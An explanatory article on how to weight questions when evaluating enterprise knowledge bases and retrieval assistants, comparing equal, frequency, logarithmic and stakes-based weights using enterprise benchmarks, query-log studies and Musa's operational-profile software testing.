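# Weighting Evaluation Questions by Frequency and Organisational Value

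## What it means to weight a question set

A question set is a collection of questions with accepted answers. Organisations use it to test a knowledge base, the body of documents (manuals, policies, wiki pages, old support tickets) from which their staff and AI systems draw answers. Someone puts the questions to the system, marks the replies and averages the marks. Weighting determines how much each question counts in that average. It also affects curation, the work of deciding which documents to write, update, merge, keep or remove. A curator trying to raise the score, whether a person or an AI agent, will focus on the documents needed to answer the most heavily weighted questions.

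Suppose a company's employees ask its assistant two questions. They ask how to reset a password 20,000 times a year, and each wrong answer wastes about ten euros of an employee's time. They ask how to shut off the gas in the boiler house during a leak once a year, and a wrong answer could cost a million euros, not counting any harm to the people in the building. An assistant that gets only one of the two questions right scores 50% on a plain average, whichever one it is, even though the single gas leak error could do more damage than a year of password errors.

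### How questions test documents

Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a typical case, a one-month pilot with 55 users in support, operations, compliance and product management. For each query, the system added the top-ranked documents from wikis, policy manuals, knowledge base articles and product documentation to the model's prompt, and the model wrote a reply that cited them.

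The assistant can answer correctly only if a correct document exists, the search step finds it, and the model reads it properly. A wrong answer therefore does not by itself show that the document is at fault. To score the knowledge base rather than the whole assistant, a tester keeps the model, the search step and the prompt fixed, changes only the documents, and runs the same questions again. The change in the score is then due to the documents, at least for that assistant. With a different search step, other edits might have raised the score.

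### The weighted score and five weights

Write s for the result on a question, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), and w for its scoring weight. The weighted score S multiplies each result by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights:

S = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Only the proportions between weights matter. Doubling every weight changes nothing, and neither does counting costs in cents instead of euros.

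Five choices of w cover most of what organisations do. Equal weighting sets w to 1 for every question. Frequency weighting sets it to f, the number of times people ask the question in some period. Logarithmic weighting uses log(1+f), so a tenfold rise in use adds a roughly fixed amount. In base ten, a question that comes up 100 times weighs about 2 and one that comes up 1,000 times weighs about 3. Adding 1 gives a question that came up once a small positive weight instead of zero, and the base of the logarithm cancels out of S. Weighting by stakes uses c, the harm that one wrong answer does to the organisation or to others. The fifth choice is the product f × c. The table gives the share of the total weight that each scheme assigns to the two questions above.

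| Weighting | w | Password reset | Gas-leak shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Frequency | f | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| Logarithmic | log(1+f) | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Stakes | c | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| Frequency times stakes | f × c | 16.7% | 83.3% |

An assistant that can answer only questions about resetting passwords can score anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100% depending on how the questions are weighted, even if its answers and documents stay the same.

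The phrase "log frequency" is ambiguous. It can mean a count taken from a query log, the file in which a search engine or assistant records what people typed, or the logarithm of that count. The password question has a log frequency of 20,000 in the first sense and about 9.9 in the second (using natural logarithms), so two colleagues who agree to "weight by log frequency" may build very different tests. It is safer to call the count "frequency" and to keep "logarithmic" for the transformed number.

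Both senses occur together in *vstash* (2026), which describes a search tool for AI agents. Its developers recorded how often each passage had come up, gave older uses less weight over time, and added a log(1+f) term to the formula that ranks search results. On a test collection of 5,000 documents, with simulated usage, every setting they tried made the ranking worse, one of them by 9.0%. A frequently used passage may not be relevant to the query. This result concerns document ranking, so it is not evidence against logarithmic weights in a test, where f is the question's frequency.

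### Why expected loss leads to frequency times stakes

If an organisation wants to lose as little as possible through wrong answers, the choice among the five weights is no longer a matter of taste. Let p be the chance that the assistant answers a question wrongly. Over a year people ask the question f times, the assistant gets it wrong f × p times on average, and each error costs c. The expected loss is the sum over all questions:

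L = Σ(f × p × c)

Now let s stand for the chance of a right answer, so that p = 1 − s. Substituting gives

L = Σ(f × c) − Σ(f × c × s) = Σ(f × c) × (1 − S)

where S is the weighted score with w = f × c. The sum in front does not depend on the documents. Whatever raises this S lowers the expected loss, and in exact proportion. In the example the sum is 1.2 million euros. The assistant that knows only passwords scores one sixth and loses a million a year; the one that knows only the gas procedure scores five sixths and loses 200,000.

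Most of the other weights are then special cases. Frequency alone is right when every error is equally serious, stakes alone are right when people ask every question equally often, and equal weights are right when frequency times stakes is the same for every question. Logarithmic weighting matches expected loss only if stakes fall as frequency rises, in proportion to log(1+f)/f. For the two questions above, this means assuming that an error about gas is about 1,400 times as serious as an error about passwords, rather than the 100,000 times assumed earlier. An organisation that adopts the logarithm as a compromise is therefore making an assumption about stakes, usually without examining them.

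The derivation assumes that costs add up, so that the hundredth error does as much harm as the first. It also assumes that people keep asking as often when the answers get worse, which real employees may not do. A refusal to answer needs its own cost, since it seldom does the same damage as a wrong instruction. The weights also depend on the cost estimates. If the gas error cost 100,000 euros instead of a million, the password question would carry two thirds of the weight. Logged frequency can also mislead. In a year without a leak, the gas question has a count of zero, so f, log(1+f) and f × c all give it zero weight. Expected loss should be calculated from the rate at which the question is likely to come up, which for rare emergencies has to be estimated from a source other than the log.

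### When weights change the verdict

The gap between a weighted score and the plain average equals the covariance of weights and results divided by the average weight. Weighting therefore changes the score much only if the weights differ substantially and the system does systematically better or worse on the heavily weighted questions.

In two recent evaluations, weighting changed the scores little. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) marks each answer on eight criteria, with weights meant to reflect the organisation's tolerance of risk, from 0.20 for avoiding invented content down to 0.10. Making the weights equal typically moved the composite score by less than 3%. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about office files, had experts rate the importance of each assertion used in marking, and these ratings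 moved its scores by under three percentage points. The ratings did change which model led in one industry, where the top two had been nearly level, but the experts differed in how readily they gave high ratings, so even that change may reflect the raters. However, both schemes weight parts of an answer, and within a narrow range. The heaviest criterion in the first counts twice as much as the lightest, while the password and gas leak questions differ in frequency by a factor of 20,000.

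With weights that uneven, rankings can flip. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, tested web search engines on queries from people who wanted one particular page. Their main measure draws clicks at random, so each query counts in proportion to its traffic. On that measure dense retrieval, which compares texts by meaning, put the right page first 24.8% of the time, and BM25, an older method that matches words, managed 9.1%. When they counted each query once, BM25 led by 18.0% to 15.0%. Anyone choosing between those two systems would have picked a different one under each weighting. (For training their own model Xu and colleagues took a middle course, with a query's share of the examples growing as the square root of its clicks; such sampling rates are a separate matter from scoring weights.)

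### How unevenly people ask

There is less evidence on workplace use than on web traffic, and most of it is old, but it points to a heavy tail, where many rare items together make up a large share of the total.

Stenmark's *Analysing Terms, Pairs, Triplets and Full Queries Used in Intranet Searching* (2007) examined the internal search engine of a Swedish manufacturer with more than 80,000 staff. In one week of October 2004, its users typed 30,719 search words, 9,037 of them distinct. The 100 most frequent words accounted for 23.0% of use. The words that occurred only once were 57.3% of the distinct words but 16.9% of use. If each distinct word were a question, these once-only words would make up 57.3% of an equally weighted score and 16.9% of a frequency-weighted one.

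Stenmark, however, warned against treating words as questions. The company's own name was the most frequent word in all three of his logs, but only 34 of the 2,782 queries containing it consisted of the name alone. "Password" was the tenth most frequent word in 2004 and ranked twenty-fifth as a complete query, but it is not possible to tell from either rank how many people wanted a reset. Popularity also shifted, so frequency weights taken from an old log become outdated. Only 25 queries were among the top 100 in 2000, 2002 and 2004, and about two thirds of the queries that ever reached a top 100 did so in only one of those years.

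*Enterprise search and discovery capability* (Cleverley and Burnett, 2019), a later study, counts whole queries. Martin White, a search consultant, reported it in the trade outlet CMSWire (White, in *Unpacking the Complexities of Enterprise Search Behavior*). The study followed one multinational oil and gas company from 2013 to 2015. Each month, about 70,000 staff made more than 450,000 queries on the company's search engine. The 30 most frequent searches fell from 14% of all queries to 8% over the period. White linked the fall to users' growing experience. But the number of searchable items also doubled, to over 150 million, which gave people more to look for, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. At least 86% of searches were outside the top 30 at both the start and the end of the period.

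It also matters which queries top these lists. In another CMSWire article, *Enterprise Search*, White described a month's log from a technology manufacturer with about 75,000 employees. All of the top 20 queries came from people trying to open an application, such as the one for booking rooms. At Jupiter, almost half of the queries that stayed in the top 100 throughout were names of in-house systems. A link is enough to answer these queries, so nobody needs to write a document. A frequency-weighted set copied from such a log would give much of its weight to things that a document curator can barely affect.

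Some logs have a shorter tail. In *What's the intention behind your query?*, Löser, Barczyński and Brauer analysed a May 2007 sample of searches from SAP's website for software developers and found only 12,608 distinct queries in 408,370 searches. Each distinct query came up 32 times on average, and the top 200, or 1.6% of distinct queries, made up 33.0% of searches. The site was public and served a community of over a million people with a common interest in one firm's products, which may explain the repetition. The log also covers a month, whereas Stenmark's covers a week, and the longer the period, the more often a query that looked unique turns up again. A support desk with one product may well resemble the SAP site more than Jupiter.

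Failed searches should be counted too. *Enterprise Users and Web Search Behavior* (Lewis, 2010) found that 16.34% of some 65,000 internal queries at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States returned nothing. Some of those queries must have been misspelled. Others may reflect needs that no existing document covered, which a question set written from the existing documents would miss.

### Rare wordings and rare needs

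All these figures are counts of character strings. In the SAP log, trimming spaces and ignoring capital letters reduced 14,408 distinct queries to 12,608. Spelling mistakes, abbreviations and paraphrases split one need into many more distinct queries, each of which looks rare.

*Heads and Tails* (Downey, Dumais and Horvitz, 2007) analysed about ten million web query events and found that people often type both common and rare queries in pursuit of the same goal. A more detailed follow-up, *Understanding the Relationship between Searchers' Queries and Information Goals* (Downey, Dumais and colleagues, 2008), measured how often a query and its goal differ in rarity. It used the last search result a person clicked in a session as a stand-in for the goal, and counted a query or page as rare if nobody in the data had used it in the previous week. The first query of a session and its goal were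 both rare or both common only 66.5% of the time.

The mismatch ran in both directions. About one in five sessions with a common goal began with a rare query, such as "webmb" typed by someone looking for the health site WebMD. Nearly half of the sessions with a rare goal began with a common query. For example, a person who wants the Florida prison service may just type "prisons". Similarly, a worker who smells gas may type "gas" or "emergency number", so a rare and dangerous need appears in the log as a common query. The last click only roughly indicates what someone wanted, since people sometimes give up, and the data are from 2006. Still, the mismatch is too large for raw query counts to show how common each need is.

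The first query succeeded in 27% of sessions with a rare goal, compared with 64% of those with a common goal. If workplace assistants follow the same pattern, the more heavily weighted questions will be easier, and a frequency-weighted score will be higher than an unweighted average.

Queries therefore have to be grouped by meaning before they are counted. A workable procedure is to clean up spelling and capitals, cluster the queries by similarity or by the document that answered them, and have someone who knows the business check the clusters, especially where the stakes are high. Clusters that are too broad hide a gas leak among questions about the heating, while overly narrow ones again make a common question look like many rare ones.

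### Logs of workplace assistants

People write to an assistant in sentences, which show more of what they need than one or two search words do. The largest recent study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat. Questions about the user's own company made up roughly a third of the information seeking. On the US Labor Department's list of work activities, the top 25 covered about two thirds of what users were trying to do. This is not clear evidence of another long tail, and the study cannot show how often a given question recurs, because each activity is a broad class ("respond to customer problems") and the researchers dropped any class below 0.05% of use.

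An interface can also affect the counts. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment in which about a third of logged queries used a plain search mode, typically with short keywords. Search mode was the default for much of the logging period, and its share fell sharply once the default changed, though the physicists' needs presumably stayed much the same.

*What Students Actually Ask* (Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count of needs. It covers 4,093 support queries recorded over nine weeks in an Indian internship programme, 871 of which were linked to the FAQ entry that had answered them. The ten most used entries accounted for 38.0% of these links. Thirty entries, 26.5% of the total, each answered one of the linked queries, so they would make up 26.5% of an equally weighted score but about 3% of a frequency-weighted one. The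 grouping was inconsistent, as 47 repeated query texts were linked to an entry on some occasions and resolved without one on others.

Gupta and colleagues also found that at least 20.4% of all queries were about the progress of a pending submission, such as a certificate awaiting approval. The answer differs for each person and changes from day to day, so no stored entry can contain it. Weighting questions by their frequency in this log would therefore put at least a fifth of the score on questions whose answers a curator could not improve by editing entries.

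## Enterprise benchmarks that count every question once

Public benchmarks for workplace assistants usually give every question the same scoring weight, so the number of questions their designers include of each kind acts as a weight for that kind. A kind with 175 questions counts 17.5 times as much as a kind with 10, regardless of how often employees ask each kind or how much harm a wrong answer does.

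### Questions written from documents

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of how well assistants answer questions using a company's internal documents. Real company files are confidential, so the team had language models write about 500,000 documents for an invented technology firm, Redwood Inference. The documents imitate nine sources, from about 286,000 Slack threads to about 5,000 Confluence pages. To reproduce the disorder of real company files, the team misfiled 8% of the documents and added near-duplicates with altered facts.

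The 500 questions came from the documents, not from questions employees had asked. To write a "basic" question, a language model received a randomly chosen document and reused some of its words. For a "semantic" question, the model also received a random document but avoided its wording. For questions that need several documents, the model explored the collection with file-search tools or worked from documents planned for the purpose, such as a near-duplicate pair. Each question has an accepted answer and a list of facts the answer should contain.

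The team wrote more questions than it needed and ran three search systems to check whether other documents also answered them. It discarded every question that needed a correction and randomly sampled the rest to reach the paper's "desired volume per category". The team did not factor usage or the cost of errors into these volumes.

A language model judges whether each reply is correct and what share of the listed facts it contains. That share is the reply's score, unless the reply is wrong, in which case it scores zero. The leaderboard ranks systems by their average score over all 500 questions.

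Sun and colleagues tested BM25 (the word-matching method), vector search (which compares texts by meaning) and an agent that explores the files with command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote and graded the answers for all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last row is recalculated so that each category counts for a tenth.

| Category | What a question needs | Questions | BM25 | Vector | Agent |
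|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One document, some shared words | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Semantic | One document, few shared words | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Intra-document reasoning | Distant parts of one document | 40 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Project related | Several documents from one project | 40 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Constrained | The one match among similar documents | 30 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
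| Conflicting information | The valid one of two versions | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Completeness | Every relevant document | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Miscellaneous | Informal or oddly filed documents | 20 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Information not found | Recognising that no answer exists | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| High level | An overview of the whole company | 10 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
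| **Average by question** | | 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| **Average by category** | | | 71.1 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

BM25 gave the most correct answers, but the agent's answers contained more of the listed facts (61.1% against 56.0%). Vector search came last even on the semantic questions, which were meant to suit it. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models behind vector search were trained on public web text and handle project codenames and internal acronyms poorly.

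### What the category sizes assume

Basic and semantic questions make up 60% of the score. BM25 answered 87 more questions correctly than vector search, and these two categories account for 66 of them. When every category counts equally, BM25's lead shrinks from 17.4 points to 10.6. Vector search could overtake it only if the weighting very heavily favoured the one category where vector search does better, by one question out of ten.

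The order of the other two systems depends more on the mix of questions. The agent leads vector search by 9.2 points overall, but it answered 15 of the 40 project questions correctly, against 21 for vector search. Project questions make up 8% of the benchmark. If they made up more than about 43% of a company's use, with the other question types in the same proportions to each other, vector search would score higher overall.

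The split between basic and semantic questions is in effect a guess that for every seven employee questions that reuse the document's words, five do not. BM25's accuracy drops from 79.4% on basic questions to 44.8% on semantic ones, so its overall score would be 65.3% instead of 68.8% if the sizes of the two categories were swapped. A company could check the split against its own query log.

Source types have unplanned weights too. Slack threads make up 56% of the documents and Confluence wiki pages 1%, but they are the subject of almost the same number of basic questions (21 and 19). A given wiki page is about 50 times as likely as a given Slack thread to have a basic question written about it. Sun and colleagues point out that wiki pages and tickets more often contain a definitive, self-contained answer. Employees may well rely on wiki pages to a similar degree, but the benchmark contains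 no data on use that could confirm this.

These proportions would also affect what a curator fixes. Of BM25's 156 wrong answers, 69 are to semantic questions and only 2 are to questions about conflicting documents. A curator trying to raise this average would add alternative wordings to documents rather than reconcile contradictory ones, which could gain at most 0.4 points. A completeness question depends on 6.5 documents on average but is worth the same 0.2 points as a basic question that depends on one. In a real company, two contradictory versions of a safety procedure might be the most harmful defect in the store.

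### Averaging by question or by group

When questions fall into groups, an average can weight either the questions or the groups equally. Suppose there are K groups, and group k has n questions and an average result of s. Averaging by question gives Σ(n × s) / Σn, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Averaging by group gives Σs / K, so all groups count the same and each question's weight is proportional to 1/n.

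A small test in *UniDataAgent*, by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), shows the difference clearly. Most of them work at the telecoms company China Unicom. Their system writes business reports using an ontology, a structured record of what each company metric means and how to calculate it. They compared the system with ordinary document retrieval on 40 real company questions, sorted into three groups.

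| Group | Questions | Document retrieval | UniDataAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right metric and scope | 22 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Comparing all regions | 11 | 63.6% | 100.0% |
| Diagnosis across several metrics | 7 | 57.1% | 100.0% |
| **Average by question** | 40 | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| **Average by group** | | 67.5% | 97.0% |

Document retrieval did best on the largest group, so its average falls when the groups count equally. The new system made both its errors in that group, so its average rises. With the same answers, the new system's lead grows from 22.5 points to about 29.5.

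Which average is better depends on where the questions came from. If the 40 were a random sample of what managers ask, the average by question would approximate frequency weighting, but Duan and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. The average by group would suit a company that considers the three kinds of task equally important, but it depends on how the questions are grouped. Merging the two smaller groups into one of 18 questions would cut the lead to 24.0 points. The average by group is also less stable, since one more correct diagnosis would add 4.8 points to document retrieval's score, almost the whole difference between its two averages.

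Some benchmarks do average by group. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a project of the software company Salesforce, reports the plain mean of four scores, for questions about content (238 questions), people (260), customers (130) and artifacts such as documents and code changes (187). Customer questions are therefore 16% of the set but 25% of the average.

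This choice changes the ranking. The researchers ran the same search agent with eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Llama 4 Maverick leads o4-mini by type, 29.0 to 28.5, but a recalculation by question puts o4-mini ahead, 29.1 to 28.6. DeepSeek-V3, which scores only 5.9 on customer questions, moves from sixth place to fourth. The best system, an agent using GPT-4o, stays first, with 33.0 by type and 31.5 by question.

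Choubey and colleagues also wrote 699 questions that the documents cannot answer, and sensibly scored them separately. If all 1,514 questions counted once, a model with no access to any document would have the top score in the main comparison, 43.8. It answered almost none of the answerable questions but usually declined to answer the others. Unanswerable questions would make up 46% of the score, compared with 4% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench.

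### Logs and stakes in other question sets

Domain experts wrote 41 templates for the Salesforce questions, based on searches they considered common, such as finding the author and reviewers of a product's requirements document, rather than on a log. The team then filled in the templates for 30 invented products. The number of questions of each type therefore depends on how many templates the experts wrote for it and how often the simulated documents could support them.

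For *EKRAG*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from the log of a chatbot released by their employer, the chip company NVIDIA. They sorted about 200 queries from the company's finance analysts into a list of question types. Fourteen annotators then wrote questions of these types from company documents, skipping any documents that did not yield a coherent question. The log therefore shaped the types but not the number of questions in each. The paper gives no counts by type, and its totals disagree (1,347, 1,348 and 3,200), so readers cannot work out the weights. The first version also leaves out regulatory filings, although finance analysts presumably ask about them.

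Yu and colleagues mention stakes in that paper only as motivation. They warn that an outdated revenue figure could lead to bad decisions or even panic in the stock market, but they give questions about revenue no extra weight.

The Bloomberg pilot in *EvidenT* comes closest to frequency weighting. Users submitted about 4,000 queries, and about 500 of these became the test set. The paper does not describe how the developers selected them. If they drew queries at random and kept repeats, a need that came up 40 times would appear about five times in the test, so counting each entry once would weight needs by frequency. Removing repeats would undo this weighting. Even a random draw would have only a one in eight chance of including a query asked only once.

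Bloomberg's developers account for the consequences of errors differently. They treat any invented link as unacceptable, whatever the question, and suggest that other companies could relax the system's checks in lower-risk deployments. Both rules apply to a whole deployment, so they don't distinguish a question about a typeface from one about a legal deadline.

Commercial tools can make equal weighting the default. Google Cloud's *Evaluate search quality*, a guide to testing company search in Gemini Enterprise, recommends queries that reflect users' search behaviour. However, each entry in the test file has a query and the documents it should find, but no field for a weight. The tool reports averages and the result for each query, so a company that wants other weights has to apply them to the individual results itself.

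### What is rare in a "rarity-aware" score

Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, proposes a "rarity-aware" score for search results. "Rarity" refers to how scarce good passages are among the candidates for a single question, not to how rarely the question is asked.

The method begins with a pool of candidate passages for each question, which a language model grades from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (clearly answers the question). A grade 5 passage always has a weight of 1. The weight of a grade 4 passage depends on how many passages of each grade the pool contains:

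w₄ = min(0.5 × n₅ / n₄, 1)

Here n₅ and n₄ are the numbers of grade 5 and grade 4 passages. With 10 grade 5 passages and 20 grade 4 passages, each grade 4 passage has a weight of 0.25. With 2 grade 5 passages instead of 10, that weight falls to 0.05, so it takes twenty grade 4 passages to match one that answers the question. Grade 3 passages follow a similar rule with a cap of 0.25, and lower grades have zero weight. The score is the total weight of the passages retrieved, divided by the highest total possible for the same number of passages from the pool.

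Dallaire then averages over questions, counting each one once, so the questions themselves have equal weights.

Dividing by the best possible result makes sense for comparing search systems on a fixed collection, but it makes the score unsuitable for judging the collection. If the pool has no grade 5 passage, grade 4 passages receive the full weight of 1, and a system can score 100% without finding a real answer. If nothing in the pool reaches grade 3, the question drops out of the average. A curator could therefore delete the only document that answers a question without lowering the score.

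### How well the case for equal weights holds up

Equal weights are transparent because anyone with the results can recompute the average. Sun and colleagues also published results by category, so readers can test other weights, as above. The choice of category sizes is not transparent, however, and contributors can influence it. If several departments contribute questions to a shared set, the one that writes the most gets the most weight.

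Systems can also be compared using unequal weights, as long as every system is scored with the same ones. Sun and colleagues score every leaderboard entry against the same fixed answers, and Google Cloud recommends reusing one query set so that results are fair and repeatable. Both practices would work just as well with unequal weights. Equal weights also don't make scores comparable between two companies' document stores, because each company needs questions about its own products and rules, and 80% on one set may be harder to reach than 90% on another.

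Equal weights also avoid disputes over how much harm an error does. But they assume that frequency times stakes is the same for every question, which is a strong assumption. In the earlier example, the gas leak question should have five times the weight of the password question. An estimate that is off by a factor of three in either direction is still closer than equal weights, which are off by a factor of five. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for a company that has no idea which of its questions are common or high-stakes, but few companies know so little about questions like these two.

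The strongest argument for counting every question once is that equal weights give the most precise average. If results on different questions are independent and vary about equally, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average over (Σw)² / Σw² questions, where w is each question's weight. With equal weights, this is the full number of questions. When the ten categories of EnterpriseRAG-Bench count equally, its 500 questions give only as much precision as about 252 equally weighted ones. If a single question had half the total weight, that number would fall to about 4, and the score would mostly depend on whether the system got that question right.

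A company can avoid much of this loss by writing more questions of the important types instead of giving each one more weight. If overview questions deserve 20% of the score, it can write 100 of them for a set of 500, where EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 10, and still count every question once. This works for broad topics, but a single procedure such as the gas shutdown allows only a limited number of different questions, and a system would mostly get a hundred rewordings of the same question all right or all wrong.

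## Software testing in proportion to use

Software testers also have to work from a sample, because a program accepts far more combinations of input than anyone can try. John Musa, a manager at AT&T's Bell Labs who began working on the problem in the 1970s, based his sample on how customers use the product. This is frequency weighting, and it has the same difficulty with questions like the one about the gas leak. Sampling statistics offer a way to ask such questions often without distorting the score.

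### The operational profile

Musa's method starts with an operational profile, a complete list of the operations a system performs, each with its probability of use. An operation is a whole task, such as forwarding a fax. Musa (1996) explained in *The Operational Profile* that the original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that the measured reliability would reflect real use. In a question set, a group of questions with the same meaning corresponds to an operation, and its probability is its share of all the questions people ask.

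To build a profile, testers list everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators and other machines, and then count or estimate how often each operation occurs. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, recommend taking these frequencies from system logs, data from earlier releases and the sales forecasts in the business case, and estimating them only as a last resort. They estimate that building a profile takes about half an hour of staff time per operation, for a list of 20 to several hundred operations.

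Their example is Fone Follower, a telephone service that forwards a subscriber's calls. The table shows how they divide 500 new tests by use alone.

| Operation | Share of use | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Handle an incoming call or fax (six operations) | 0.90 | 450 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 |
| Audit part of the number database | 0.009 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
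| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0 |

The last three operations get no tests because each one's share is less than half a test. Under equal weighting, each of the 11 operations would get about 45 tests.

### Musa and Ackerman's stopping rule

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, used the profile to decide when a program is ready for release. They distinguish a failure, where the program's output departs from its requirements, from the fault in the code that causes it. In a knowledge base, a wrong answer would be the failure, and a missing or outdated document could be the fault. Before testing, the team must define what counts as a failure, specify the profile, and set a target failure rate and a level of confidence. It then follows three steps:

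1. Select tests in proportion to the frequencies in the profile.
2. Record the processor time between failures.
3. Continue until a statistical model shows, with the chosen confidence, that the failure rate has met the target.

Processor time measures how much work the program has done. For a question set, the number of questions asked would serve the same purpose.

The team needs a model because it repairs faults during the test, so the failure rate keeps changing. In Musa and Ackerman's basic model, each repair lowers the rate by the same amount on average, which gives

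λ(t) = λ₀ × exp(−λ₀ × t / N)

where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, t is the processor time so far and N is the number of failures that would appear if testing went on for ever. They recommend a different model when use is very uneven. In that model each repair brings less improvement than the one before, since the most troublesome faults tend to show up early.

In Musa and Ackerman's worked project, testers observed 98 failures in 11.03 processor hours. The basic model put the most likely failure rate by then at 0.85 per hour, down from 13 at the start, with 95% confidence limits of 0.47 and 1.47. Musa and Ackerman read the upper limit as 95% certainty that the true rate was no higher than 1.47, but the 95% applies to the two limits as a pair. If many teams calculated such pairs, about 95% of the pairs would enclose the true rate, and about 97.5% of the upper limits would lie above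 it. This does not mean that 95% of hours would have fewer than 1.47 failures. The estimate also depends on the model being right and the tests resembling real use, and it combines failures of every severity.

The target was 0.05 failures per hour. Even the lower limit was nine times as high, so the team had to go on testing. Musa and Ackerman forecast, with 95% certainty, that the program would reach the target within 10.2 more hours. That forecast appears to be wrong. It fits their model only if the target is about 0.25. For a target of 0.05, the same calculation gives about 11 more hours at the most likely values and nearly 20 at the pessimistic limit. (A table in the article gives yet another target, 0.01.)

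The testers also limited repetition, since running nearly the same test again seldom reveals a new fault. Their sample therefore differed from real use, with failures coming twice as fast. Musa and Ackerman corrected for this afterwards by halving the measured failure rates, using the same factor for the whole program.

### Why frequent faults surface first

If a fault makes a fraction r of uses fail, the chance that n tests sampled in proportion to use will reveal it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 tests, this is 95% for a fault that affects one use in 100, and 3% for a fault that affects one in 10,000. Testers who repair the faults they find therefore tend to remove those that users would meet most often. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, gives the example of the software fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch.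 The fault had a probability of more than 1 in 100 per mission, so a modest number of realistic tests would very probably have exposed it.

Musa and Williams illustrate the gain from testing in proportion to use with two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each has ten faults, every fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team splits the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 when weighted by use. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted number falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

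However, spending all ten hours on A would reduce the number to 1. On these assumptions, the best policy is to ignore B until A has no faults left. A curator who had time for ten repairs and wanted only to raise a frequency-weighted score would treat documents the same way. In practice, faults become harder to find as their number falls, which is a reason to spend some time on B. Another reason is that a failure in B may do more harm. If it did more than nine times as much harm as one in A, all ten hours should go to B.

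AT&T reported large gains from the method. Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* says that customer-reported problems with one telephone switching system fell by a factor of ten between releases, and system testing took half as long. Strigini and Littlewood add that 20% of that system's operations made up 90% of its use. They note that AT&T used other quality techniques at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the profile. They also cite a NASA comparison in which two approaches that based tests on use needed about half the testing effort of a traditional one, but it covered only two projects per approach.

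Profiles can also influence what a product contains. In his course slides, Musa (1999) listed reducing the number of little-used operations as one application. For a document store, this would mean removing documents that few people need. That would reduce maintenance, but if use were the only criterion, the gas shutdown procedure would be one of the first documents removed.

### Rare operations and the 3/n bound

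When a tester draws 1,000 tests at random in proportion to use, an operation with a probability of 1 in 100,000 gets 0.01 tests on average. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 will include it, and the tester would need about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

A perfect test result does not settle the matter. If the true failure rate is θ, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which this probability falls to 5%:

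(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% of uses. An operation that makes up 1 in 100,000 uses could fail every time and add only 0.001% to the failure rate, so 1,000 passes are almost no evidence that it works. If each of its failures cost a million euros, the average loss would be ten euros per use, the same as if every use led to a ten-euro error.

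Strigini and Littlewood also allow for marking that misses some failures. If the marker detects only 80% of wrong answers, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 0.375% after 1,000 apparent passes. This matters when a language model marks the answers. The tests must also be independent. A hundred rewordings of one question are not, so passing them all gives a much weaker bound for that question than 3/100.

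### Severity classes and extra tests

Musa's method provides for rare operations with serious consequences in several ways, one of which is to sort failures into severity classes. *SRE Process* (1999), a set of slides on the method, defines a severity class as a set of failures that each have the same impact on users. Testers can then estimate a separate failure rate for each class, so that many minor failures, such as misplaced commas, don't obscure a rare serious one, such as a dangerous instruction.

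Each class of failure can have its own target failure rate. A table by Musa, reproduced in course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, allows one failure per hour if a failure costs $1, one per thousand hours if it costs $1,000, and one per million hours if it costs about $1 million or one or two lives. Cost times permitted rate is $1 per hour in each case, so the expected loss is the same for every class.

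Musa and Williams also require at least one test for each operation, though they would let testers skip an operation that is both very rare and non-critical. For critical operations, they multiply the number of tests by an acceleration factor, which is the failure rate allowed for the whole system divided by the rate allowed for the operation. Fone Follower is allowed to fail 100 times per million calls, but recovery from a hardware failure is allowed to fail only 0.025 times per million. The factor is therefore 100 / 0.025 = 4,000, and the number of tests for recovery becomes 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2.

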